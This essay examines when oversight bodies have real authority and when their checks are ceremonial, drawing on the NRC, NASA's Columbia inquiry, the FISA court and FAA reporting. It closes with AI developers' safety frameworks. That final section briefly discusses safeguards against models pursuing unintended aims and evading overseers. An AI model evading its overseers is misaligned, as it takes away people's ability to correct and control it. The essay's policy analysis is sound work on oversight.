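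Staff have to believe in the protection. Public Citizen's *NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy's License for Davis-Besse Reactor* reports that in a 2002 survey, only 53 per cent of the NRC's employees thought it was safe to speak up there. Public Citizen was campaigning against the plant's owner, and the agency-wide survey does not show that anyone hid a concern about Davis-Besse. But a channel that half the staff distrust will probably receive mostly complaints that are safe to make, and managers may take the silence about everything else as good news, as Occidental's did before the Piper Alpha disaster.

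Staff also need to know that somebody will respond. One way to ensure this is to make decision-makers answer objections in writing. The NRC sent such a reply after the GAO criticised its handling of Davis-Besse. It rejected two of the five recommendations, arguing that it already had enough guidance on when to shut a plant down, and that looking for early signs of decline would mean managing the company's business. It also complained that the draft lacked balance (NRC, 2004). The GAO published the letter with its own replies, so readers can judge who was right. Earlier, however, when the NRC let Davis-Besse keep running into 2002, it gave no rationale for more than a year, and the GAO could not tell whether the decision had been reasonable.

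A written answer can also be empty, like the FAA manager's reply about the 737's rudder cable. Agreement may be the easiest way to end a discussion. An NRC task force on Davis-Besse made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. By March 2004, more than half of the agency's planned actions were still not done. An answer is more useful if it names the objection, gives a reason or a date, and goes back to the person who objected, so they can say whether it addresses their point.

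### Cost, coverage and ways around them

| Design | Cost | What it catches | How the checked party can neutralise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert tests | Moderate to high, since each fake must be convincing | Checkers who do not notice a known kind of fault | Recognise the test, or ignore the result |
| Resident inspectors | High, with full-time staff at every site | Daily practice and staged compliance | Offer reassuring explanations for what inspectors see |
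| Organised dissent | Low, from an hour to several days per decision | Weak reasoning in a plan | Hear the objection as a performance and carry on |
| Staff channels and written answers | Low to run, but risky for staff if protection fails | Facts that only insiders know | Punish the reporter quietly, or reply without addressing the point |

The results of covert tests are the hardest to explain away, because the testers know the right answer in advance. The GAO needed only three fake applications to distinguish Coast from two more careful boards, though its investigation of the whole system lasted from January 2008 to March 2009. But testers can only use faults that they have thought of and can safely fake, so they could not corrode a reactor lid to see whether inspectors noticed.

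Resident inspectors can find faults that no tester has imagined, but they cost far more than testing. Organised dissent is cheap enough to use on every major decision, so it easily becomes a routine agenda item. Staff reporting channels provide the most specific information, but they depend most on the goodwill of the organisation being checked, unless an outside body receives the reports.

The NRC could have tested its inspectors without touching a reactor, by slipping a photograph of a rust-stained lid into the records they review and counting how many called a corrosion specialist.

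## Is ceremonial oversight ever worth having?

A check that remains ceremonial can't warn anyone of danger. Its defenders have to argue that it may become a real check, or that it produces something useful besides a verdict. Both arguments have some evidence behind them, much of it from studies of single organisations.

### Rules that came into use later

Even a rule that an organisation adopts to look legitimate, the kind Meyer and Rowan described, can come into use years later. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) follows a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formula for allocating its budget. At first, officials kept the formula for show and divided the money by their own judgement. To keep up the show, the agency had to hire people who understood such methods, and these people believed in the formula. As older officials left and the newcomers gained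 influence, the agency began to use it for real decisions.

In *The Myth Incarnate*, Tim Hallett (2010) describes an American elementary school he observed for two years. The school was formally committed to accountability, but teachers had long run their classrooms as they liked. When a new principal took the commitment literally and enforced it, teachers lost routines they had relied on and called the result "turmoil".

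In both places the rule already existed, so nobody had to persuade anyone to adopt a new one. This is probably the best reason to tolerate an empty procedure. A new manager who wants the warehouse's fire door checked can insist that the guard follow the log's instructions, without asking the owner to approve a new duty.

However, Tilcsik and Hallett studied organisations where people did start following the rule in practice, so we can't use their work to estimate how often this happens. Neither study was designed to show that the agency spent its money better or that the children learned more. People can also come to believe in a procedure without serving its purpose any better. The researcher in Power's story came to collect evidence of her impact sincerely, but this didn't make her research more useful.

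### Promises that other people can quote

A company that announces a goal it hasn't met may give other people a way to press it to meet that goal. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, made this argument about corporate social responsibility (CSR), the commitments companies make on matters such as pollution and human rights. They thought a gap between words and actions could stimulate improvement, even if the company never fully lived up to its words.

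The three returned to the idea in *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), using the philosophy of language. Some statements, such as promises, commit the speaker to doing something, and listeners may hold a company to a commitment it never meant to make. The oil company BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" promised nothing definite, but it inspired parodies and increased the pressure on BP to phase out fossil fuels.

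Managers often stay vague for this reason. "We will be CO2 neutral by 2030" gives a critic a date and something to measure, while "sustainability remains an integral part of our objective and values" is compatible with almost any behaviour. Christensen and colleagues note that vagueness also lets people with different views support the same goal while interpreting it differently. Vagueness may therefore help a company adopt a goal and later avoid meeting it.

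Some managers use public statements to bind their own organisations. Lisa Koep interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and one executive called such statements a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing's *Companies need to be ambitious with their CSR strategies*. But people who write these statements for a living have reason to think they matter. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a study of an award-winning cosmetics company, also found that high aspirations raised employees' moral expectations, which made some of them more inclined to see a shortfall as hypocrisy.

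Even a privacy policy that nobody inside a company has read can become the basis of a legal case against it. American companies in the 1990s were mostly free to have no privacy policy, but the Federal Trade Commission could act against deceptive statements. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, a website host, of passing on users' personal information after telling them it would not do so without permission, and the company settled.

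Empty procedures also leave records with names on them. Haddon-Cave used BAE Systems' own reports to show which hazards were still open, and House investigators traced questions about MCAS through Boeing's files. These records helped people assign blame and reform the system, but they did not save the passengers and crew. People who expect a later inquiry may also be more careful about what they sign, though they may equally decide to write nothing down.

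### The cost of false assurance

Haddon-Cave thought a bad safety case was worse than none. That is true if people do less because they believe the document. Suppose the warehouse supervisor would check the fire door every Friday if there were no log, so it could stay wedged open for a week at most. With a log, she sees seven signatures and goes home without checking the door. The door may then stay wedged open for a year, and the owner is worse off than with no log, even if signing it takes no effort.

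Ceremonial oversight does less harm when it fools nobody. The regulator in Gujarat thought the old pollution audits were useless, so the audits probably didn't stop it from taking other action, although plants still had to pay for them. False assurance does more damage when the person relying on it can't judge how the organisation produced it, as with the government assurance number held by the GAO's fake device company.

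An empty procedure can also stop people from asking for a real one, since the organisation can reply that it already has a procedure. This may matter more than the money and hours the procedure uses, which are easier to see.

### When courts took the procedure as proof

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying a case in which the law came to accept empty procedures. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure what would count as compliance, so they introduced grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) summarises her argument that these practices appeared to prohibit discrimination but did little to change it.

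*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) calls the next step "legal endogeneity", meaning that the law takes its content from the organisations it is supposed to control. Managers and personnel staff first came to treat the procedures as signs of a fair employer. Lawyers then cited them in court, and judges increasingly inferred from their presence that an employer had not discriminated. The paper distinguishes opinions in which a judge only mentioned a procedure from those in which the judge accepted it without asking whether it worked.

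*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined federal opinions from the first 35 years after the Act and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on these procedures. This doesn't prove that the procedures decided the cases. A judge who already favours the employer may cite its grievance procedure as an extra reason, and some employers with good procedures presumably had not discriminated. But neither possibility explains why a judge would not ask whether anyone had ever won a grievance.

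The inference also gets weaker as more employers adopt the procedure. Suppose that 40 per cent of fair employers and 10 per cent of discriminating ones have a grievance procedure. If half of all employers are fair, an employer with a procedure has an 80 per cent chance of being fair. Once courts reward the procedure, nearly every employer adopts one. If the shares rise to 95 and 90 per cent, the chance falls to about 51 per cent, so having a procedure is hardly evidence of fairness.

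The Supreme Court built a form of this reasoning into harassment law in 1998. In some cases an employer can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton*, one of the two cases that established the rule, the city had a policy but had never distributed it to the lifeguards concerned, and the defence failed. A court can therefore take procedures into account without being misled, but only if the judge asks what happened to the people the policy was for.

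### Persuading firms or punishing them

Judges work in an adversarial system, and many of them still accepted the paperwork, so a more adversarial approach would not by itself have prevented the problem. Regulators have long argued over how adversarial to be. Those who favour deterrence want inspectors to penalise violations, because firms break rules when it is profitable. Those who favour cooperation think most firms will comply if inspectors explain and advise, and that punishing every violation teaches firms to hide problems and produce defensive paperwork. Supporters of deterrence reply that friendly inspectors end up accepting promises.

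In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed combining persuasion with punishment in an enforcement pyramid. A regulator normally starts at the bottom, with persuasion. If the firm doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the firm's licence. It moves back down when the firm cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works better when everyone knows which penalties can follow, and that a regulator with only one drastic penalty will rarely dare to use it.

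The design borrows from game theory, where a player who cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move often does well over many rounds. It depends on the regulator noticing when a firm stops cooperating. Suppose a firm saves 30,000 a year by breaking a rule, and strict treatment afterwards costs it 10,000 a year more than friendly treatment. If the regulator notices within a year, just over three years of strict treatment wipe out the gain. If the regulator takes five years to notice, wiping out the gain takes more than fifteen. A cooperative regulator therefore needs working oversight at least as much as a strict one does.

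Short and Toffel's findings on self-regulation fit this account fairly well. In Gujarat, the regulator seldom punished small violations, so the middle of the enforcement pyramid was missing.

The pyramid suits firms that the regulator meets often, over faults that build up slowly. It works much less well for a single catastrophic failure, because the regulator can't wait for a second offence to get stricter. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that a cooperative regulator might come to side with the firm. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations and the right to take legal action themselves. These groups would have the strongest reason to quote a company's promises back to it.

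### Pilots, NASA and the FAA

Aviation is a good test of whether trust and enforcement can coexist, because regulators want pilots to report mistakes for which the regulators could punish them. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

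The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the reports go to NASA. NASA has no power over pilots and returns an identification strip to each sender as proof of the report. The FAA can't use the report to punish the pilot. If the agency learns of the violation another way, it can still make a formal finding, but it normally waives the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and pilots lose it for a time after an offence.

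This arrangement avoids much of the conflict because one body learns from reports while another enforces the rules using evidence it gathers itself. The FAA gives up little, because it would not have heard about most of these mistakes anyway. However, the reports can't be used to tell how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many pilots stay silent.

The FAA had the same office both cooperate with an airline and police it, and the programme went badly wrong. Airlines that disclosed their own violations could avoid fines if the violations had stopped. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. The airline's FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, but Southwest flew the aircraft on 1,451 more flights before dealing with the problem. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. In 2008 the agency proposed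 a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest later settled for less. The disclosure accurately described the missed inspections, but nobody had confirmed that the planes were out of service.

A harsh response to the Southwest case might have ended leniency for every airline, which would have stopped most disclosures. A narrower remedy is to keep the leniency but have someone outside the office that manages the relationship with the airline check that the problem was fixed. Employers can also destroy trust on their own. In 2008 American Airlines' reporting programme for pilots lapsed when the company and the pilots' union could not agree on protection from discipline.

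### When ceremony turns real and when it hardens

The agency Tilcsik studied changed because the empty procedure brought in people who believed in it. Larger samples also suggest that policies work better when someone is responsible for them. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Making particular people responsible, such as a committee or a diversity manager, did most to increase the share of white women and of black women and men in management. Diversity training and evaluations did least, but they worked better where an employer had also made someone responsible. Employers chose their programmes, so those that appointed someone may have cared more to begin with.

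A person in charge of a policy can also keep it ceremonial, as Power's chief impact officer did. A specialist is more likely to put a policy into practice if managers judge them by what happens in the workplace.

Crilly and colleagues found that managers deliberately faked compliance when they knew much more than their critics did, and muddled through when different groups wanted different things from the company. Giving outsiders more access should help in the first situation, but in the second it may only produce more complaints, since no single change would satisfy everyone.

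Outside pressure also depends on someone outside wanting real oversight. Research on decoupling usually supposes that policymakers who promote a practice believe in it. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) disputes this. A government may want to be seen to have acted, and a company may want to be seen to have complied. An empty procedure then suits both, and neither has a reason to change it. American employment law may have made this worse, since an employer that had won a case with an untested procedure had less reason to test it.

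Managers who keep repeating an aspiration without admitting that practice falls short may also make the gap harder to close. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues that such talk first attracts employees' scrutiny and then leads them to disengage, and that improvement requires managers to open the talk to disagreement. The argument is theoretical, but it fits Merton's remark that ritual has gone furthest when nobody bothers to claim that the procedure works. Employees who complain about an empty check are still judging it by its purpose.

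The case for keeping a ceremonial check depends on how often such checks become real and how often real ones become ceremonial, and nobody has measured either rate. Suppose a ceremonial check has a 5 per cent chance each year of becoming real, and a real one has a 20 per cent chance each year of becoming ceremonial. Over the long run, the check will be real a fifth of the time. Keeping it is then better than having no check only if a year of the real check does more than four times as much good as a year of the ceremonial one does harm. If responsible staff or a watchful public doubled the first rate and halved the second, the check would be real half the time, and a year of the real check would only have to do more good than a year of the ceremonial one does harm.

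An organisation that doesn't know these rates could give each procedure an expiry date and renew it only if the procedure has changed a decision or caught a planted fault since the last renewal.

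## How can an outsider tell whether an oversight body has real authority?

An organisation can search its own files to see whether a check has ever changed a decision. A journalist, investor or patient usually knows only that a board has approved a project, and has to judge from outside how much weight to give the approval.

### What an approval is worth

For the fire-door log, we compared the probability of a signature when the door is broken with the probability when it works. We can test any body that approves things in the same way, by dividing the share of unsafe projects it passes by the share of safe projects it passes. Statisticians call the result a likelihood ratio.

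Suppose a lenient board and a strict board each review the same 1,000 projects, of which 10 per cent are unsafe. The lenient board passes 99 per cent of the safe projects and 95 per cent of the unsafe ones. It therefore approves 891 safe projects and 95 unsafe ones, so about 9.6 per cent of its approved projects are unsafe, barely below the original 10 per cent. The strict board passes 95 per cent of the safe projects and 20 per cent of the unsafe ones. It approves 855 safe projects and 20 unsafe ones, so about 2.3 per cent of its approved projects are unsafe.

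The lenient board's likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or 0.96, and the strict board's is 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or 0.21. Multiplying the odds that a project is unsafe (here 1 to 9) by the ratio gives the odds after approval, so an approval carries no information when the ratio is 1. The same ratio applies when unsafe projects are much rarer, as long as they are no harder to recognise. If only one project in a thousand were unsafe, the strict board's approval would lower the risk to about one in 4,700.

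The strict board refuses 45 safe projects and the lenient one refuses nine, but the strict board also stops 75 more unsafe projects. Strictness is worthwhile if passing an unsafe project does more than about half as much harm as refusing a safe one. If only one project in a thousand is unsafe, passing an unsafe project has to do more than 50 times as much harm as refusing a safe one, which is easily true of an airliner but perhaps not of a new staff canteen.

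An outsider can seldom calculate what share of unsafe projects a board catches, because nobody has a list of the unsafe projects. Covert tests and back-checks can produce such a list, but they need a fair number of cases. A board that misses 26 per cent of unsafe projects would still catch ten out of ten planted faults about one time in twenty.

### Why refusals are a poor guide

In the example, the strict board refuses 125 projects out of 1,000 and the lenient one refuses 14, so counting refusals would rank them correctly. But people who submit projects learn what a strict board will reject. If they repair nine in ten of the unsafe projects before submitting them, the strict board receives ten unsafe projects and 990 safe ones. With the same standards, it refuses eight of the unsafe projects and about 50 of the safe ones. Its refusals fall by more than half, while the share of approved projects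 that are unsafe falls from 2.3 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

If applicants bring a strict board only safe projects and learn to document them to its satisfaction, it might refuse fewer projects than a lenient board does. So a board that refuses almost nothing may be idle, or it may frighten people into doing the work properly.

An outsider can learn something from a board's approval rate if they know roughly what share of the submitted projects are unsafe. If 10 per cent are unsafe and the board approves 99 per cent of all projects, it must be approving at least nine in ten of the unsafe ones. But if only one project in 200 is unsafe, a board with the same approval rate could be rejecting every unsafe one.

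### A court that approves almost everything

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may wiretap or search people it suspects of acting for foreign powers. It works largely in secret, and the targets aren't there to object. For years the official statistics showed the court approving more than 99 per cent of applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp.

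Walton (2013), the court's presiding judge, told senators in his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* that the statistics left out most of the court's work. The government normally sends a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff examines it, often phones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge on duty. The judge may be ready to approve it, or may want more facts, a hearing, a shorter period of surveillance or extra reporting. The staff lawyer tells the government, which can then amend the application, argue for it, submit it unchanged or drop it.

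The official statistics counted only final applications, so an application that the government dropped after a discouraging telephone call never appeared as a refusal. The court found that 24.4 per cent of matters between July and September 2013 changed substantively because of its questions or actions, not counting corrections of typing errors.

Walton admitted that whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be a judgement call. He had "every reason to believe" that the three months were typical, but the court had only just started counting. Its staff also already knew that Congress was waiting for the figure, which may have made them more demanding or more generous in what they recorded. The law professor Stephen Vladeck, quoted in the technology magazine CIO, called the data "practically useless" without a better idea of what the court was asking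 for.

Texas Public Radio (2013) noted that the letter could support the opposite reading. Court staff sometimes met government lawyers two or three times a week, which might suggest that the court was cooperating with the government rather than checking it. Such meetings are a real check when a staff lawyer asks for more evidence and the government gives up on a target. If the staff lawyer only suggests a better way to phrase the evidence, the application improves but the surveillance stays the same.

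The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) has since published both counts together. In 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and modified eight of them. Of the 257 proposed applications it received for surveillance, physical searches or both, it granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The court therefore modified or denied, at least in part, about 3 per cent of applications on the first count and 39 per cent on the second.

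The second count makes it hard to call the court idle, since its decisions evidently depend on what the government submits. We still can't calculate a likelihood ratio from it, because we don't know how many applications the court should have refused. The court also relies on the government for its facts. At a hearing, the judge can question the lawyer who prepared the application and a witness from the agency that wants the surveillance, but neither is likely to mention a fact that the agency has overlooked. An independent reviewer could check each claim in a sample of approved applications against the investigators' files.

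Walton also defended the court by comparing it with the courts that rule on criminal wiretaps, which refused only five of 13,593 applications between 2008 and 2012. That shows the surveillance court was no more compliant than those courts, but they may have been either good at screening applications or lax about approving them. If anything, the figures are a reason to ask the same questions about criminal wiretaps.

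### The safety staff who worked for the shuttle programme

NASA's safety organisation looked stronger on paper than the surveillance court, because NASA said that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during the launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA's claim about stopping work did not reflect reality.

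Safety staff were supposed to challenge the shuttle programme, but they depended largely on it for their funding. The programme's budget affected how much safety it could "buy" from the safety organisation at each NASA centre. The safety staff also couldn't do detailed analysis of their own, so they had to accept the programme's engineering work or argue in committee against people who almost always had more information.

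One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters. He ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters while also advising the programme's manager on safety, so he had to independently assess his own activities. The Senate Commerce Committee has described a similar conflict at General Electric, where an engineer had to prepare engines for tests that he also conducted for the FAA.

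Foam had struck a shuttle two flights before Columbia's last flight. The reviewers cleared the next flight by repeating earlier assessments of foam loss. While Columbia was in orbit, the chair of the team managing the mission asked to see that reasoning and wrote in an email that it was "lousy".

Engineers assessing damage to the space shuttle Columbia from a foam strike asked for pictures. Programme managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the strike was dangerous without images that could have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that programme leaders had decided the strike was a maintenance problem long before any analysis began. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but said little.

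Several outsiders had described weaknesses in NASA's safety oversight before the Columbia disaster. After the Challenger disaster, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created an office in 1986 but did not give its head that authority. In 1990 the GAO found that the safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. It called for central funding, which NASA never introduced. A task force reported in 2002 that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission.

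Outsiders did not always notice, though. In 1996 NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress set up after a fatal fire in 1967, concluded that handing shuttle operations to a single contractor had created no unacceptable risks. The panel could only advise. Universe Today's *NASA Safety Panel Resigns* reports that all nine members resigned after the Columbia report and criticism from Congress.

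The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with organisations that had better records. In the US Navy's submarine safety programme, managers can't relax a requirement without approval from the people responsible for it. NASA listed 4,222 component failures that would each have destroyed the shuttle and its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body with about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, independently verifies Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets had a failure rate of 2.9 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones.

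The rocket figures come from an Aerospace Corporation briefing, and commercial rockets may have differed in age and design, so we can't attribute the whole gap to independent checking. The Board still recommended that NASA create a technical authority with the sole power to grant waivers, its own funding from headquarters, and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

Such an authority might not have saved Columbia. Shuttles had returned safely after foam strikes for 22 years, and independent engineers might also have grown used to the strikes. But some engineers were worried enough to ask for pictures, and the authority could have ordered them.

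Technical authority has remained a problem at NASA since the shuttle's retirement. The safety panel's latest annual report, which NASA announced in February 2026, still listed it among the agency's biggest challenges. The same month NASA published an inquiry into the 2024 test flight of Starliner, Boeing's crew capsule, whose two astronauts had to come home on a SpaceX mission. NASA's administrator said that a hands-off approach to Boeing had left the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify the spacecraft confidently, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. EarthSky (2026) reported that the programme managing Boeing's contract had at first investigated itself. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, saw many of the problems that he and his colleagues had found when they studied Columbia, including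 technical experts' difficulty in expressing dissent.

### Nine signs of authority

An outsider who can't measure an oversight body's likelihood ratio can look for the features it needs to have a good one, though each of these is easy to imitate.

| Sign | What to look for | How to fake it | A case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to stop | A law or charter that lets the body halt work without the consent of those it checks | Grant the power, then ignore anyone who uses it | NASA claimed any employee could stop work, but the shuttle programme at times disregarded safety time-outs |
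| Use of that power at a cost | A launch, sale or deadline that the body delayed against managers' wishes | Credit the body with a delay that had another cause | The US nuclear regulator drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant, then let it run into 2002 |
| Review before the decision is fixed | Drafts that reach the body while changing them is still cheap | Consult the body after managers have promised the result to others | The surveillance court normally gets proposed applications seven days ahead |
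| Own budget and appointment | Money and jobs that do not depend on the people it checks | Draw a separate box on the organisation chart and keep paying for it from the same budget | The shuttle programme bought its safety support from NASA's centres |
| Direct access to evidence and staff | Members who choose what to see and whom to question | Supply slides and prepared witnesses | Managers refused the pictures that Columbia's engineers wanted |
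| Enough skilled people | Staff with the time and knowledge to redo part of the analysis | Count heads or qualifications | The FAA had 24 engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing's 1,500 representatives |
| Written reasons when overruled | A reply that answers the objection and goes back to whoever raised it | Reply that everyone followed the procedure | An FAA manager's answer about the 737's rudder cable |
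| Findings tracked to closure | Evidence that somebody fixed the fault and checked the repair | Reclassify the problem as acceptable | NASA closed a finding on foam once losses had returned to their usual level |
| Detection of planted faults | Results from tests that the checkers could not foresee | Use easy faults, or warn the checkers | Coast IRB approved the GAO's fake medical device |

The same likelihood ratio shows how useful each sign is. If ceremonial bodies have a written power to stop work almost as often as real ones do, an outsider learns almost nothing from finding that power in a charter. But suppose 30 per cent of real bodies have stopped something expensive in the past five years, while 2 per cent of ceremonial bodies appear to have done so. An outsider who started with even odds should then be about 94 per cent confident that a body with such a record has real authority.

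Not having stopped anything expensive is much weaker evidence that a body lacks authority. On the same figures, a body that has stopped nothing expensive in five years still has a 42 per cent chance of having real authority. It may be new, or the people it checks may fix their plans early.

Combining the signs into a score would be a mistake. An organisation with a capable legal department can supply a charter, polite written replies and a tidy log of closed findings, so all three together may be little better evidence of authority than one. A serious weakness can also outweigh several strengths. NASA's headquarters safety office signed the certificate of readiness for each shuttle flight, but the signature meant little when the office had no independent analysis to base it on.

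### What shows from outside

Charters, laws and the names of the people who make appointments are often public. Budgets take more work to examine, but the GAO didn't need an accident to find out who paid NASA's safety staff. Customers and the press tend to notice when a body stops something expensive, although they may not learn why. The number of staff is usually easy to find, but it doesn't show whether they understand what they are checking.

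Some organisations also have to publish the outcomes of reviews. According to U.S. Courts, American law requires the surveillance court's yearly figures to include the orders it granted and modified, the applications it denied and the outside advisers it appointed. The advisers matter because they let the judge hear from someone other than the government. A year with no appointments wouldn't prove that the court was lax, but it would mean that no outside adviser had raised an objection.

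Checking the remaining signs usually requires inside access. An outsider can't see whether managers had already made up their minds when the board met, whether its members got the documents they asked for, or whether a closed finding led to a repair. The results of covert tests are often secret, as at American airports. Outsiders learned how Boeing had handled questions about MCAS because congressional investigators could obtain internal emails, in an 18-month investigation that followed two crashes.

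People without those powers can sometimes learn from others who have inside access. Former employees may talk, and staff surveys can show whether people trust the reporting channels. An organisation might also let an auditor in and allow them to publish without its approval. But if the organisation chooses the auditor, pays the fee and edits the report, the outsider still has to judge an approval without independent inside evidence.

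### When people learn which signs count

Every published sign of authority gives someone a reason to produce it, as American courts gave employers a reason to adopt grievance procedures. If Congress judged the surveillance court by the share of applications it changed, government lawyers could ask for six months of surveillance when they needed three, and the judge could cut the request to three. The share would rise without protecting anyone. There is no sign that this has happened, but the published totals would not show it if it had. Similarly, a board under pressure to show refusals could reject a few weak projects that managers were already prepared to abandon.

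A decision to cancel a profitable launch is harder to fake, because the company loses the money whatever its motive. But the company can still misstate its reason. If a product isn't ready, the company can postpone it and credit its safety board. To check whether the board caused the delay, an outsider can ask for the date of its written objection and compare it with the date when engineers first reported the delay.

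Sampling makes the other signs harder to fake. If an outsider asks a board for ten objections that led to changes, nearly any board could find them in a few years of work. But if the outsider picks ten entries at random from the full log and asks for the evidence on each, the organisation would have to doctor most of the log to be confident of passing. This only works if the organisation doesn't know in advance which entries the outsider will pick. The log will also leave out objections that people were afraid to write down, so the outsider should ask some staff in private whether they have raised anything that isn't in it.

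## Do AI companies' own safety frameworks and boards bind them?

An outsider trying to judge whether NASA's flight reviews showed learning or drift would have wanted to know what finding, chosen in advance, would ground the shuttle. Several AI developers have published answers to that kind of question in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies linking dangerous capabilities in their models to required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists elements such as conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, and oversight of whether the company follows its own policy.

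OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold for cyberattacks if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, and must "halt further development" until it has specified what protection would meet a Critical standard.

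OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Management can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. On paper, the advisory group is much like the shuttle programme's safety staff, who could argue their case but had no power to decide.

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and noted that new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account. Outsiders can cite the promises in these frameworks, as they could with privacy policies in the 1990s. But OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it meets Californian and European rules, and described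 the *Preparedness Framework* as including practices that go beyond the law, over which a regulator may have little power.

Seven experts graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Anthropic received the best mark for its safety framework, a B−, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel concluded that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. It could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and it urged OpenAI to prevent management from overriding its advisory group.

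The Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Institute organised. Its panel members also chose their own weights for the grading. The point about OpenAI's management doesn't depend on the grades, because anyone can confirm it in OpenAI's own text. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before several companies faced the hardest tests of their rules.

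### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

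Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors kept going. This argument is serious because if the most careful developer stops, less careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses the money and models it needs for safety research. Anthropic also changed the pledge openly, though keeping the words and ignoring them would have looked better from outside.

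But the condition makes the rule much weaker. The company itself judges whether it has a significant lead over all its rivals, and only one company can have such a lead at a time. If every developer adopted the same policy, it could bind at most one of them, and none in a close race, when managers have the strongest reason to cut corners.

The Institute's panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and called this a "moving goalpost". Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed a pause, but only if developers in several countries stop together on terms that each can verify. Neither company has defined what would start or end such a pause.

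### The clause behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. As a precaution, it treated the model as High for cyber capability, the first time it had done so for any model. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a High cyber model needs safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale use inside the company. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

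The text gives both sides some support. The list of required safeguards doesn't make them conditional on long-range autonomy. That condition appears beside the list, in the explanation of why the capability is dangerous, where OpenAI discusses models that combine hacking skill with "Long-range Autonomy". The critics' reading is more natural, because a company that wanted a condition on a requirement could have put it in the requirement. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, since a model that can't act alone for long is less able to evade its overseers.

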